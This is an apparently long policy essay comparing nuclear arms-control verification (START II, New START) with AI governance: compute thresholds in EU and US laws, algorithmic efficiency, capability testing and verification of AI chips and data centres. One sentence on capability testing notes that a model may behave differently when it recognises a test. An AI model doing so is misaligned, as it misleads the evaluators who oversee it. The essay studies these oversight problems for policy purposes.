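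The treaty addressed the fear of a first strike more directly than any earlier limit, because it would have left an attacker only one warhead to destroy in each silo. Inspectors could look for a second warhead, as they already checked the number of warheads attributed to each missile under START I, and a hidden one would have been a clear violation.

The collapse of the Soviet Union had made this agreement possible. Relations had improved, and Russia could not afford to replace all its aging missiles. But the terms favoured the American force, which relied more on submarines. Many Russian legislators objected that their country would have to give up its best missiles and build many new single-warhead ones just to reach the permitted total. They also worried about uploading, because the United States could have returned up to 1,000 warheads to 500 Minuteman IIIs that had been reduced from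 three warheads to one.

The American Senate approved START II in January 1996. In 1997 the two governments agreed to extend the deadline for reductions from 2003 to the end of 2007. The Russian parliament approved the treaty in April 2000, but on the condition that it would take effect only if the United States approved related agreements on missile defence, which the Senate never considered. The United States left the ABM Treaty on 13 June 2002, and Russia announced the next day that it no longer considered itself bound by START II.

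The United States nevertheless retired its last MX in 2005 and finished reducing its Minuteman IIIs to one warhead each in 2014. Russia kept many of its MIRVed ICBMs and began deploying another, the Yars, in 2010.

Another treaty, signed in Moscow in May 2002, required each country to reduce its strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 by the end of 2012. It contained no counting rules or inspections of its own. Inspections under START I continued until that treaty expired in December 2009.

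### New START: counting the warheads on board

Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in Prague on 8 April 2010. PIR Center (2021), a Russian research organisation, attributes the quick negotiations to strong political will on both sides. Both also needed to replace the expired inspections. The treaty limited each country to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 deployed warheads, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not, as summarised in *The New START Treaty* (2026) by the Russian state media outlet Sputnik.

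For ballistic missiles, New START replaced attributed numbers with the actual number of reentry vehicles on board. Each country declared its totals every six months and gave each missile a unique identifier. Inspectors could visit a base with deployed weapons ten times a year. Once they named the base, the host restricted movements there, and when they arrived, it told them how many reentry vehicles each deployed missile carried. The inspectors then chose a missile, and the host opened it so they could check the declared number. As before, the host could cover the reentry vehicles. Inspectors could use radiation detectors to confirm that an object declared non-nuclear was not a warhead.

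The inspectors saw only a small sample of each force, so they were much more likely to find large violations than small ones. If one missile in ten carried more warheads than declared, and the inspectors chose ten missiles at random each year, the chance of missing every violation in a year would be 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent. The chance of finding at least one would therefore be 65 percent in one year and 96 percent over three. If only one missile in fifty broke the rules, the chance for one year would fall to 18 percent. But with 660 missiles, one extra warhead on every fiftieth would add only about 13 warheads to a permitted total of 1,550.

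Counting actual warheads also let a country meet a lower limit while giving up fewer missiles. In *Is 720 the new 700?* (2010), the analyst Jeffrey Lewis made what he called a wild guess about the planned American force. He assumed one warhead on each of 420 Minuteman IIIs and an average of four to five on each of 240 Trident IIs. The table applies the successive rules to those 660 missiles.

| Agreement | Unit | Count for the same 660 missiles |
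|---|---|---|
| Interim Agreement, 1972 | Launchers | 660 launchers |
| SALT II, 1979 | Launchers for missile types tested with MIRVs | 660 MIRV launchers |
| START I, 1991 | Three warheads per Minuteman III, eight per Trident II | 3,180 warheads |
| New START, 2010 | Warheads on board, using Lewis's guess | About 1,490 warheads |

The New START figure is less than half the START I figure because many of the places for warheads on the missiles are empty. It more accurately describes how many warheads the force carries on a given day, while the START I figure is a better guide to how many it could carry after uploading. The difference, about 1,690 warheads, is roughly as large as the number of warheads deployed.

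PIR Center credits the Russian delegation with the 800 limit, which restrained this potential by including launchers that were empty or under repair. The American delegation wanted to keep monitoring factory gates and to exchange telemetry without limit. Russian negotiators saw no value in these measures because they would not check any specific New START limit. The treaty ended the factory monitoring and limited the telemetry exchange to five launches a year on each side.

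New START still did not limit stored warheads, and it counted each bomber as one warhead. Topwar's *Ядерный арсенал США, 2026 год* (2026), a summary of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*' annual estimate, gives about 1,370 American warheads on ballistic missiles and 300 weapons at bomber bases in February 2026. Together they exceed the treaty's limit of 1,550, but the treaty would have counted the bombers instead of the weapons at their bases. About 1,930 more warheads were in storage as insurance against technical failures or political surprises.

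The two sides also disagreed over launchers that the United States said it had converted. It had closed four of the 24 tubes on each of its 14 missile submarines, which accounts for the 56 Trident launchers that Russia accused it of wrongly excluding. According to Sputnik, Russia also objected to the exclusion of 41 B-52 bombers and claimed that the United States was 101 above the limit. The United States considered the conversions valid. As at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, the two sides could agree on the number of launchers while disagreeing about what those launchers could do.

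### The end of New START

Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, during the war in Ukraine, and stopped providing notifications. By then the two sides had built up a large record of each other's forces, with more than 25,000 notifications over the treaty's lifetime, according to NPR's *For the first time in decades, the U.S. and Russia have no limits* (2026). But such a record becomes less useful as forces change. In January 2026 the State Department still estimated that Russia had not significantly exceeded the limits, according to CBS News' *Last arms control treaty limiting U.S., Russian nuclear weapons expires*.

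The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Its terms allowed only one extension, which the two governments had used in 2021, but they could have continued to observe the limits informally. President Putin had offered in September 2025 to do so for another year. President Trump rejected the offer on the day of expiry, calling the treaty badly negotiated and asking for a new, modernised one. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said an agreement without China was impossible. Russia's Foreign Ministry said both countries were free to choose their next steps.

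In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides discussed a future agreement. Such a deal would have lapsed in August, and an unpublished understanding gives neither side the right to inspect. Both countries again rely only on national technical means for verification, as they did in 1972.

Some American analysts want to fill the empty places. The Atlantic Council's *Why US strategic nuclear forces must expand after New START* argues for about 2,400 deployed strategic warheads in the near term, to deter both Russia and China. That is about 730 more than the roughly 1,670 on missiles and at bomber bases in early 2026. The stored warheads are enough in number to supply the increase, but some don't fit missiles, and the United States plans to retire several hundred of the stored warheads by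 2030.

The evidence that the United States has begun adding weapons is thin. On 10 February, Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) reported that the Navy had started putting more missiles on some submarines, though it wrongly called them ICBMs. In October, *Fewer Boomers. Fewer Tubes. More Adversaries*, by the US Navy officer Howard (2026), still described 20 of the 24 tubes on each submarine as operational. The February report may have referred to early work on reopening the other four. Neither account shows that crews have put extra warheads on missiles already in service, a change that would be much harder to see from outside.

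Moscow partly attributes the treaty's end to this potential. In July Gennady Gatilov, Russia's ambassador to the United Nations in Geneva, blamed Washington's readiness to use its "breakaway nuclear capability", according to Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear Capability* (2026). He probably meant the ability to return stored warheads to missiles. The accusation leaves out Russia's suspension of the treaty, which had made it harder to know what either side was deploying.

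No successor to New START was in place by November 2026. On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports no timetable and no plans for arms control talks. Gulf News' *Trump, Xi, Putin reaffirm nuclear war's catastrophic stakes at Shenzhen summit* likewise found no negotiating format or commitment to a new treaty. China still rejects three-way reductions, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than the other two.

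## Training-compute thresholds and the AI progress they do not register

Several laws in Europe and the United States regulate AI models according to their training compute, the total amount of computation used to train them. During training, computers adjust the billions of numbers inside a model, called its parameters, until it performs well at a task such as predicting the next word of a text. Lawmakers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Like the launcher count of 1972, training compute is a measurable proxy for what worries officials, in this case capability, meaning what the finished model can do.

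Unlike SALT I, these laws do not cap anything. A company that crosses the threshold takes on duties, such as testing its model and reporting accidents, but may use as much compute as it can afford.

### The thresholds in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act has the lowest threshold for the most capable models, 10^25 FLOP. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which includes amendments to July 2026, the law presumes that a general-purpose model above this level has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. The presumption works like the START I rule that counted every SS-18 missile as carrying ten warheads, regardless of how many it actually carried. The European Commission can also put a model below the threshold in the same category if it finds equivalent capabilities or impact.

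Developers of such models must evaluate them, test whether they can be made to misbehave, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack (Uuk, 2026, *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*). Developers of other general-purpose models have lighter duties, mainly documentation.

Three American states use a threshold ten times higher.

| Law | Threshold, FLOP | Status | Main duties |
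|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Rules due to become enforceable in August 2026 | Evaluation, adversarial testing, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | In effect since 1 January 2026 | Transparency and incident reports; published safety framework for large developers |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Similar to California's |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Signed 6 July 2026 | Similar, plus yearly independent audits of large developers |

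California's law defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above the threshold. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The penalty for a violation is at most $1 million, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

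There is no equivalent federal law. President Biden's 2023 executive order used a 10^26 FLOP threshold for some requirements, but it is no longer in force. A more recent Trump administration order sets up a voluntary scheme and has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models it covers, as Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports.

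### Why lawmakers chose compute

Compute is a single number that a developer can calculate before training begins. Training a standard language model takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. Meta trained Llama 3 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The Austrian regulator RTR arrived at about the same figure, according to *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, an article in the German trade press.

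A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second in a format common in training, and a large cluster might achieve 40 percent of that in practice. At this rate, 100,000 chips would pass 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days. A regulator can therefore attach duties to a model before it exists, which would be impossible if the duties depended on testing the model's abilities.

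Training compute was also reasonably well connected to capability. More compute lets developers train larger models on more data, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that this has improved performance across many tasks. The most compute-intensive models were also the most expensive, so a high threshold left out universities and small companies.

Verification is weaker than it was for silos. American analysts counted Soviet launchers without asking Moscow, whereas outsiders can only estimate the compute behind most commercial models because their developers do not publish it. *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* makes this point about models in the class of GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. Regulators depend mainly on what companies report, although they have legal powers over those companies that neither superpower had over the other. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes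 California's approach as one in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check the claims.

### Raising capability without more training compute

A threshold in FLOP measures how much arithmetic a developer used, but not how well. Better algorithms get better performance from the same number of operations. One large improvement came from the transformer, a design published in 2017 that replaced older networks for processing text. Another came when researchers found that many models were too large for the amount of text they were trained on, and that a smaller model trained on more text would do better for the same compute. Developers can also improve the training text by removing duplicates and errors.

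Reinforcement learning after the initial training has become another major source of progress. The model attempts problems, such as mathematical questions with known answers, and the training process strengthens the patterns that led to correct solutions. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the computation counted toward California's threshold includes the original training, later fine-tuning on selected examples, reinforcement learning and other major changes to the model. But the law gives every operation the same weight, even though one spent on reinforcement learning may raise capability more than one spent on initial training.

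This difference appeared in two models that OpenAI released in 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, concluded that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out about six months earlier. OpenAI had concentrated on reinforcement learning instead of another very large initial training run, and GPT-5 was clearly better at mathematics and programming. Epoch had to estimate the compute for both models because OpenAI published neither figure, and it expected later models to use more compute again. If those estimates are right, a threshold between the two would have covered GPT-4.5, the weaker model, but not GPT-5.

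California's law would still have covered OpenAI in that case, because making one model above the threshold is enough to qualify a company as a frontier developer. The gap would have affected duties tied to a particular model, such as publishing a report on its capabilities and safety tests before release.

Developers and users can also use more computation when the model answers. A model can write out a long chain of reasoning before it replies, or try a problem many times and select the best attempt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists this as a way to improve a system's output, but the legal thresholds do not count it. A model can therefore become more capable after release without any change to its training compute.

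A developer can also use distillation, which trains a smaller model to reproduce a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions. The smaller model gains some of the benefit of the stronger model's training compute without repeating it. The original New York law covered models distilled from a frontier model, but the legislature later dropped that clause to bring the law closer to California's, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* confirms that the final law leaves distilled models out. A distilled model falls under it only if its own training exceeds 10^26 FLOP.

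### How fast efficiency improves

Researchers express gains in algorithmic efficiency as the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. At a rate of three times a year, a result that took 900 units of compute would take 300 a year later and 100 the year after.

Epoch's researchers arrived at their 2024 estimate of about three times a year by comparing how well language models from the previous decade predicted text and separating the effect of greater compute from that of newer methods. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six times from a 2024 study. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) illustrates the lower Epoch figure with chips. If a developer needed 10,000 H100s to train a model in 2022, matching that model in 2024 would take only about 1,000.

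In December 2025 Epoch published a higher estimate of about sixfold a year, with a range from one to 50. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places models tested on different benchmarks on a single capability scale and fits a statistical model to separate the contribution of compute from that of algorithms. The size of the effect is still very uncertain, since a rate of one would mean no improvement.

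The study also tried a more direct method, looking for newer models that match older ones with less compute. The savings ranged from twofold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about tenfold. The researchers called this method "quite unreliable" because they had few suitable pairs of models. Close release dates can also distort the annual rate. If two developers release similar models a month apart, and the second used a fifth of the compute, naively annualizing that saving gives an improvement of 5^12, or about 244 million times a year.

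A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, estimated that the training compute needed to match an existing model's performance falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. Matching a model should be easier than setting a new record, because the later developer knows the goal is achievable, can copy published methods and may be able to learn from the leading model's answers. The estimate is therefore a better guide to how long a threshold can keep covering a known capability than to how fast the best models improve.

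*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that a single rate of progress applies to every developer. Its experiments suggest that the main advances help much more at large scale. At 2023 compute levels, they account for a gain of about 3,360 times over a decade, or about 2.3 times a year. Epoch's earlier work put the gain at 22,000 times, or about 2.7 times a year. For a very small training run of 10^16 FLOP, the gain over the decade might be only 20 times, or less than 1.4 times a year, which is slower than hardware improved.

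Measured on a logarithmic scale, the switch to transformers accounted for 72 percent of the gain at 2023 levels, and a better balance between model size and data accounted for most of the rest. If progress depends on a few such discoveries, a yearly average is a poor forecast for any particular year. The study covers only initial training, so it does not show how much developers have gained from reinforcement learning or longer reasoning.

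### The comparison with MIRVs

In the nine years from the end of 1969 to the end of 1978, the American missile force went from about one warhead per launcher to 4.25, growing by an average of about 17.5 percent a year. Algorithmic efficiency could produce a gain of the same size much faster. The number of years needed is the logarithm of 4.25 divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor.

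| Efficiency gain per year | Basis | Time to gain 4.25 times | Compute that matches a 10^26 FLOP model two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Low end in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 25 months | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 3 times | Epoch, 2024 | 16 months | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 6 times | Epoch, December 2025 | Under 10 months | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 16 times | MIRI researcher, low estimate for catching up | 6 months | 3.9 × 10^23 |
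| 60 times | MIRI researcher, high estimate for catching up | 4 months | 2.8 × 10^22 |

If the compute needed to match a given model falls threefold a year, a developer could match a model at the American threshold after two years with slightly more compute than the EU threshold. If it falls sixfold a year, the compute needed would drop below the EU threshold within 16 months. The last two rows warrant caution because they assume that a short record of rapid catching up also holds for much smaller training runs, where the evidence on scale suggests that progress is slower.

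New algorithms spread faster than warheads because adopting them doesn't require construction work such as rebuilding silos. A developer can use a better method in its next training run, and sometimes in a model already in service. The weight a missile could lift also limited how many MIRV warheads it could carry. Reaching a given level of performance must also take some minimum amount of compute, but no one knows what that minimum is or how close current methods are to it.

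These numbers compare how quickly two proxies became unreliable, and they do not show that AI capability grows 4.25-fold in ten or 16 months. Analysts multiply compute by the gain in efficiency to get "effective compute", the amount a developer would have needed with older methods. The number of targets that can be attacked grows in proportion to the number of warheads, but a model's performance tends to rise by a roughly similar step each time effective compute is multiplied by ten. A 4.25-fold gain is about 0.6 of a step.

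Such a step may matter little, or it may let a model complete a task it previously failed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that better algorithms can create new kinds of capability as well as save compute. The efficiency estimates also rely on benchmarks, and performance on those selected tests may change faster or slower than the ability to cause harm.

### Why compute remains useful

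Defenders of compute thresholds use them to select models for closer review and do not claim that FLOP measure danger. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) calls them the best tool then available for identifying models that might be risky, but insufficient by themselves. A threshold used this way can tolerate errors that would make a ceiling ineffective. Flagging a harmless model only leads to some unnecessary testing, and other rules may still cover a dangerous model that the threshold misses, as when the European Commission designates a model for its capabilities.

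The American threshold still does this sorting fairly well. Mondaq reported in 2026 that only a handful of models exceeded 10^26 FLOP, and that analysts expected about 30 to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The companies that train such models also have the money and staff to run the required tests.

Efficiency gains also help the companies that spend the most. A leading developer can apply a new method to a much larger training run, so it will usually keep its lead over a developer just below the threshold. If the main advances work best at large scale, they may widen the gap. A regulator who wants to examine each new capability where it first appears can therefore still look at the largest training runs, although GPT-5 shows that the largest run doesn't always produce the best model.

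This argument is much weaker for capabilities that are dangerous in themselves. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is hardly less dangerous because another company has a better model. Efficiency gains would eventually let developers train such a model below the threshold, and the leaders' progress would not prevent this.

Lawmakers can revise the thresholds, but they have to decide which of these problems to solve. A threshold meant to cover only the leading developers would have to rise about as fast as the training compute of the largest models, which has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A threshold meant to keep covering the same level of capability would have to fall as algorithms become more efficient. If compute keeps growing at that rate and efficiency triples each year, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have to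 change within two years to 2.5 × 10^27 for the first purpose or about 10^25 for the second.

The dispute over Anthropic's draft federal bill concerned the same choice. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, circulated the draft in Congress in October 2026. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected in a post that it treated models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models and would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (reproduced in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

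Sacks repeated the criticism on 30 November. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his view that compliance costs could give well-funded laboratories an advantage over smaller rivals. By then, the leading models were trained with about 10^27 FLOP, 100 times the proposed threshold. If training compute grew fivefold each year, the leading models would have passed 10^25 FLOP almost three years earlier. This supports Sacks's criticism if the law is meant for the leading models. It does not show that models at 10^25 FLOP are safe, because a model trained with that much compute in 2026 is more capable than one from 2023.

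The EU's procedure for revision is easier. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary, and lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons. The Act's introductory text, quoted by Mishcon de Reya, adds that capability tests should supplement the compute figure. But in April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to a change, though experts and EU governments had urged one and tens of models were about to cross the threshold. The July text still had the 2023 figure.

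Changing the threshold in California requires a new law. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust which developers it covered. Legislators removed that power and instead asked the Department of Technology for yearly recommendations, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The Governor of California (2025) presented the yearly review as a way to keep the law responsive to technical change. The review gives legislators a regular occasion to act, but efficiency can triple between reviews.

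### Capability tests and company size

The most obvious alternative is to test what a model can do. In proposals published on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Congress to require testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders. He also wanted the government to have the power to block the training or use of a model if its capabilities passed certain limits and its safeguards had not kept up, as InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports. Unlike the present thresholds, that power would depend on a model's capabilities and could stop a developer.

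Capability is much harder to measure than compute. A test can prove that a model has a dangerous ability, but a model that fails the test may still have it. The testers may have prompted the model badly, allowed too little time for reasoning or left out software that a determined user would add. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. A full evaluation also needs a model to test, so the developer has already done much of the training by the time the result arrives.

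Testers can also have conflicts of interest. Rif Saurous, who works for the testing organisation METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors were "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. A panel advising the state recommended licensing auditors and considering whether officials, instead of the companies, should assign their work.

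Capability tests are expensive, so someone also has to decide which of the many available models to test. For this reason, *Training Compute Thresholds* considers it misguided to ask whether capability thresholds are better than compute thresholds, and treats capability thresholds as a supplement. It also suggests effective compute as a promising measure, since this would correct for known efficiency gains. But regulators would first have to agree on how fast efficiency improves, and published estimates range from almost no improvement to a 60-fold improvement per year.

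Company size is easier to check, since revenue appears in audited accounts. New York's original law defined a large developer by compute costs, more than $5 million for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total. The amended version uses California's test of $500 million in yearly revenue. Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026 would cover a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). If Congress kept such a test in the bill, most of the start-ups that concern Sacks would be exempt until they grew large enough to meet it.

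Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #179 Part 2* that the FRONTIER Act, a competing bill in the House of Representatives, also reserves its full licensing scheme for companies with very large revenue and AI spending. These tests put the heaviest duties on companies that can afford them, but a company's finances are a poor measure of how dangerous its models are. A new company can train a powerful model with investors' money before it has any sales, and one that gives its model away may never earn much from it. California and New York use the previous calendar year's revenue, which delays the extra duties for a fast-growing company. Research spending is a better guide for such companies, but efficiency gains reduce the cost of reaching a given capability as well as the compute needed.

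Some proposals would regulate the work that produces these gains. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, November 2026) announced recommendations that would let the state cap the use of AI to develop more powerful versions of itself. CalMatters reports that developers would also have to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development. The current thresholds are based on the operations used to train a particular model, so they can miss experiments that lead to a better algorithm for the next one.

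Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a highly capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait voluntarily. Either delay could slow progress if AI systems come to do much of the research. But if other research continued at its usual pace, with efficiency growing sixfold a year, efficiency would still improve by about a third in 60 days.

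## Proposed limits on AI chips and data centres

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI, neither could demand the other's records or fine it for violations, the way European and American regulators can with the companies they supervise. Each would have to check the other's compliance from outside or negotiate access, the same problem American and Soviet officials faced in 1969.

Most proposals for such an agreement would limit computing hardware or the large training runs that need it. An early one, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), is a draft treaty that would limit compute worldwide. The reasoning resembles the case for counting launchers. Baker (2023) points out in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that progress in AI also comes from better algorithms and data, but that these are harder to track than chips. Few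 factories can make advanced chips, and a large training run needs thousands of these chips working together for weeks.

### What an outsider can see

A large data centre is at least as conspicuous as a silo. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, and servers, networking and cooling roughly double that, so a cluster of 100,000 chips needs about 140 megawatts. Such a site needs a substation and extensive cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity ends up as heat, which infrared cameras can detect even when the building is disguised. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists satellite and thermal images among the methods a government could use without the other side's consent, along with electricity data, customs records, financial records and reports from insiders.

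Power consumption gives a rough measure of computation. A cluster of 100,000 H100s that reaches 10^26 FLOP in 29 days performs about 3 × 10^11 operations per joule. An analyst who knew the power supply and the type of chip could estimate how much computing the site could do in a month. But if the operator installed chips that did three times as many operations per joule, the site would draw the same power and reach 10^26 FLOP in about ten days. Wasil and colleagues think such coarse measurements may reveal only large violations.

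Neither the images nor the total power shows what the chips are computing. The same cluster could be training a new model, answering customers' questions or simulating the climate. Analysts could not count the warheads in a closed silo, but they knew that it held a missile and what the missile was for. With a data centre, they would have to estimate the number and type of chips and also find out what the chips were doing. They might not know who was using the chips either, because a company can rent chips in another country over the internet.

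Wasil and colleagues conclude that such methods are weak against violations in software and against deliberate concealment. American officials reached a similar judgement about MIRVs in 1969.

### Designs for inspection

Wasil and colleagues compare ten methods of verifying compliance, five of which need access or new hardware. Inspectors could visit data centres, chip factories and AI developers. At a factory, they could use the floor area or the number of machines that print circuits to estimate the most chips it could make. Manufacturers could build chips that report their location or signal a prohibited use. Chips already in use lack these features, so governments would have to modify them or wait for operators to replace them.

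The study takes the limit as given and examines how to detect violations. An agreement might set a FLOP ceiling, restrict the size of data centres or prohibit certain training algorithms. Of the ten methods, a visit to the developer is the most direct way to learn that a company has found a better algorithm, because inspectors could read code and interview staff. It is also one of the visits companies would least welcome.

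One of Baker's models is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Under a similar system for AI, states would declare their advanced chips, inspectors would check the declarations, and the chips would keep activity logs that an operator could not alter without leaving traces. Baker finds that the strongest inspection systems in nuclear arms control have had no known major failure, although few states have tested them.

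Weaker inspection systems have failed. In 1991, after the Gulf War, the International Atomic Energy Agency learned that Iraq had come close to making a nuclear weapon, partly in buildings next to the ones the agency's inspectors visited. The agency's agreements with member states had concentrated on declared sites. Inspectors who visited only declared data centres would likewise leave undeclared ones unchecked.

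Baker writes in a footnote that a compute threshold should ideally change over time, so that it keeps covering high-risk development as better algorithms reduce the compute required. Two rival governments would then have to agree on each reduction in the threshold, or give an international body the power to make it.

The most detailed design comes from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by researchers at RAND and elsewhere. It covers the use of thousands of chips for several months and divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that declared work is what the operator claims, and they must also make sure that no one is doing undeclared work, either at a known site or at a hidden one. The paper proposes six largely independent layers of checks:

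- security features inside the chips, which record what the chips do
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure physical quantities such as power use
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

The sensors would work like an audit. The operator declares a training run and hands over its records in protected form. Secure computers repeat parts of the run to check that the declared code and data produce the declared model. Inspectors then use power measurements to estimate how much computing the whole site did. If the site performed about 9 × 10^25 operations in a month and the declared work accounts for only 6 × 10^25, inspectors have to ask what the remaining third was used for.

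Satellite images, the basis of verification in 1972, are only a supplement in this design. Baker and colleagues think the three layers involving staff and intelligence could provide some assurance with little preparation. An operator could probably get around the technical layers until researchers solve many open problems.

The design partly addresses the problem of algorithmic progress because it would establish which model, data and code an operator used, as well as how many operations the chips performed. An agreement could therefore require tests of the model itself. The authors caution that even perfect verification of a technical rule does not show that the rule serves its purpose. A government might prove that a model took fewer than a certain number of operations to train and still be wrong to think it safe. The launcher limits of 1972 had the same weakness, since the two sides could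 comply with them and still add warheads.

### A draft treaty that also restricts research

MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), does the most to address efficiency. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold. DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, according to the draft. The agreement would also prohibit more than 10^23 FLOP of further training on existing models. An international technical body would monitor runs above 10^22 FLOP, with access to their training data, and could adjust the thresholds.

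A ceiling on training alone would not limit AI capability for long. If efficiency tripled every year, a developer could match DeepSeek-V3 after one year with a training run at the legal limit. The draft therefore also restricts research into better algorithms, the most obvious of the "permitted channels" that Gerard Smith warned about.

Those restrictions would be the hardest part to verify. A run of 10^22 FLOP takes about a week on 16 H100s, by the draft's estimate. Sixteen chips fit in two servers and use about as much power as a few homes with every appliance running, so satellites would not detect them. Much research on algorithms needs experiments no larger than about this size. The ceiling on large runs might still slow such research indirectly, if the most valuable methods show their advantage only at large scale.

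The drafters would have preferred to limit training by the finished model's capabilities. They chose operations because these are relatively easy to define and measure, much as American officials chose launchers over warheads.

| Proposal | What it counts | Access it needs | How it deals with better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker | Advanced chips and the large training runs on them | Declarations, inspections and logs built into chips | Changes the threshold over time |
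| Wasil and colleagues | Data centre capacity and training runs | None for five methods; inspectors or modified chips for the other five | Inspectors can review developers' code |
| Baker and colleagues | Work on thousands of chips over several months | Devices in or beside the chips, staff and intelligence | Identifies the model, so that inspectors can test it |
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | Training runs, with monitoring from 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring of runs, including their data | Restricts research and adjusts thresholds |

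### More copies from the same chips

Limits on training runs do not cover the many copies of a model that a developer runs at once after training. These copies are AI's closest parallel to MIRVs, because better software lets the same chips run more of them without any change that an outsider could see.

A standard language model needs about two operations per parameter for each token it produces, so Llama 3 405B needs about 8 × 10^11 FLOP per token. If 100,000 H100s achieve 40 percent of their capacity, as in the training example, they can produce about 49 million tokens a second. That is enough to run almost a million copies at 50 tokens a second each, or about ten copies per chip. The real number would be lower, since producing text usually uses less of a chip's capacity than training does.

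Suppose the developer then makes a model that performs equally well with a quarter of the parameters. The same chips could run almost four million copies, an increase similar to the one that MIRVs brought to the American missile force. The operator would only have to load new software, and the building would look the same and draw about the same power.

The operator could instead keep a million copies and let each reason four times as long before answering, which would help with hard problems. Missile designers similarly chose whether to divide a fixed throw-weight into a few large warheads or many small ones.

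The comparison is loose in that ten warheads can attack ten targets, while ten copies of a model may repeat the same mistake or wait for each other's results. More copies help most with work that divides easily, such as searching many separate computer systems for weaknesses.

A developer able to train a leading model can always run it on a large scale. Producing a token takes about a third as many operations as training on one, so the compute that trained a model can produce three times as many tokens as the training data contained. For Llama 3 405B, that is about 47 trillion tokens. A ceiling on the number of chips would limit the number of copies, but every gain in efficiency would let the same number of chips run more of them. Limiting the chips' total operations per second instead would account for faster chips, but not for better software.

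### How long a pause could last

Amodei's proposals to Congress would restrain American companies, and the usual objection is that the United States might then lose its lead to China. A pause by both countries would answer this objection if each could detect cheating by the other in time. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how long such detection might remain possible.

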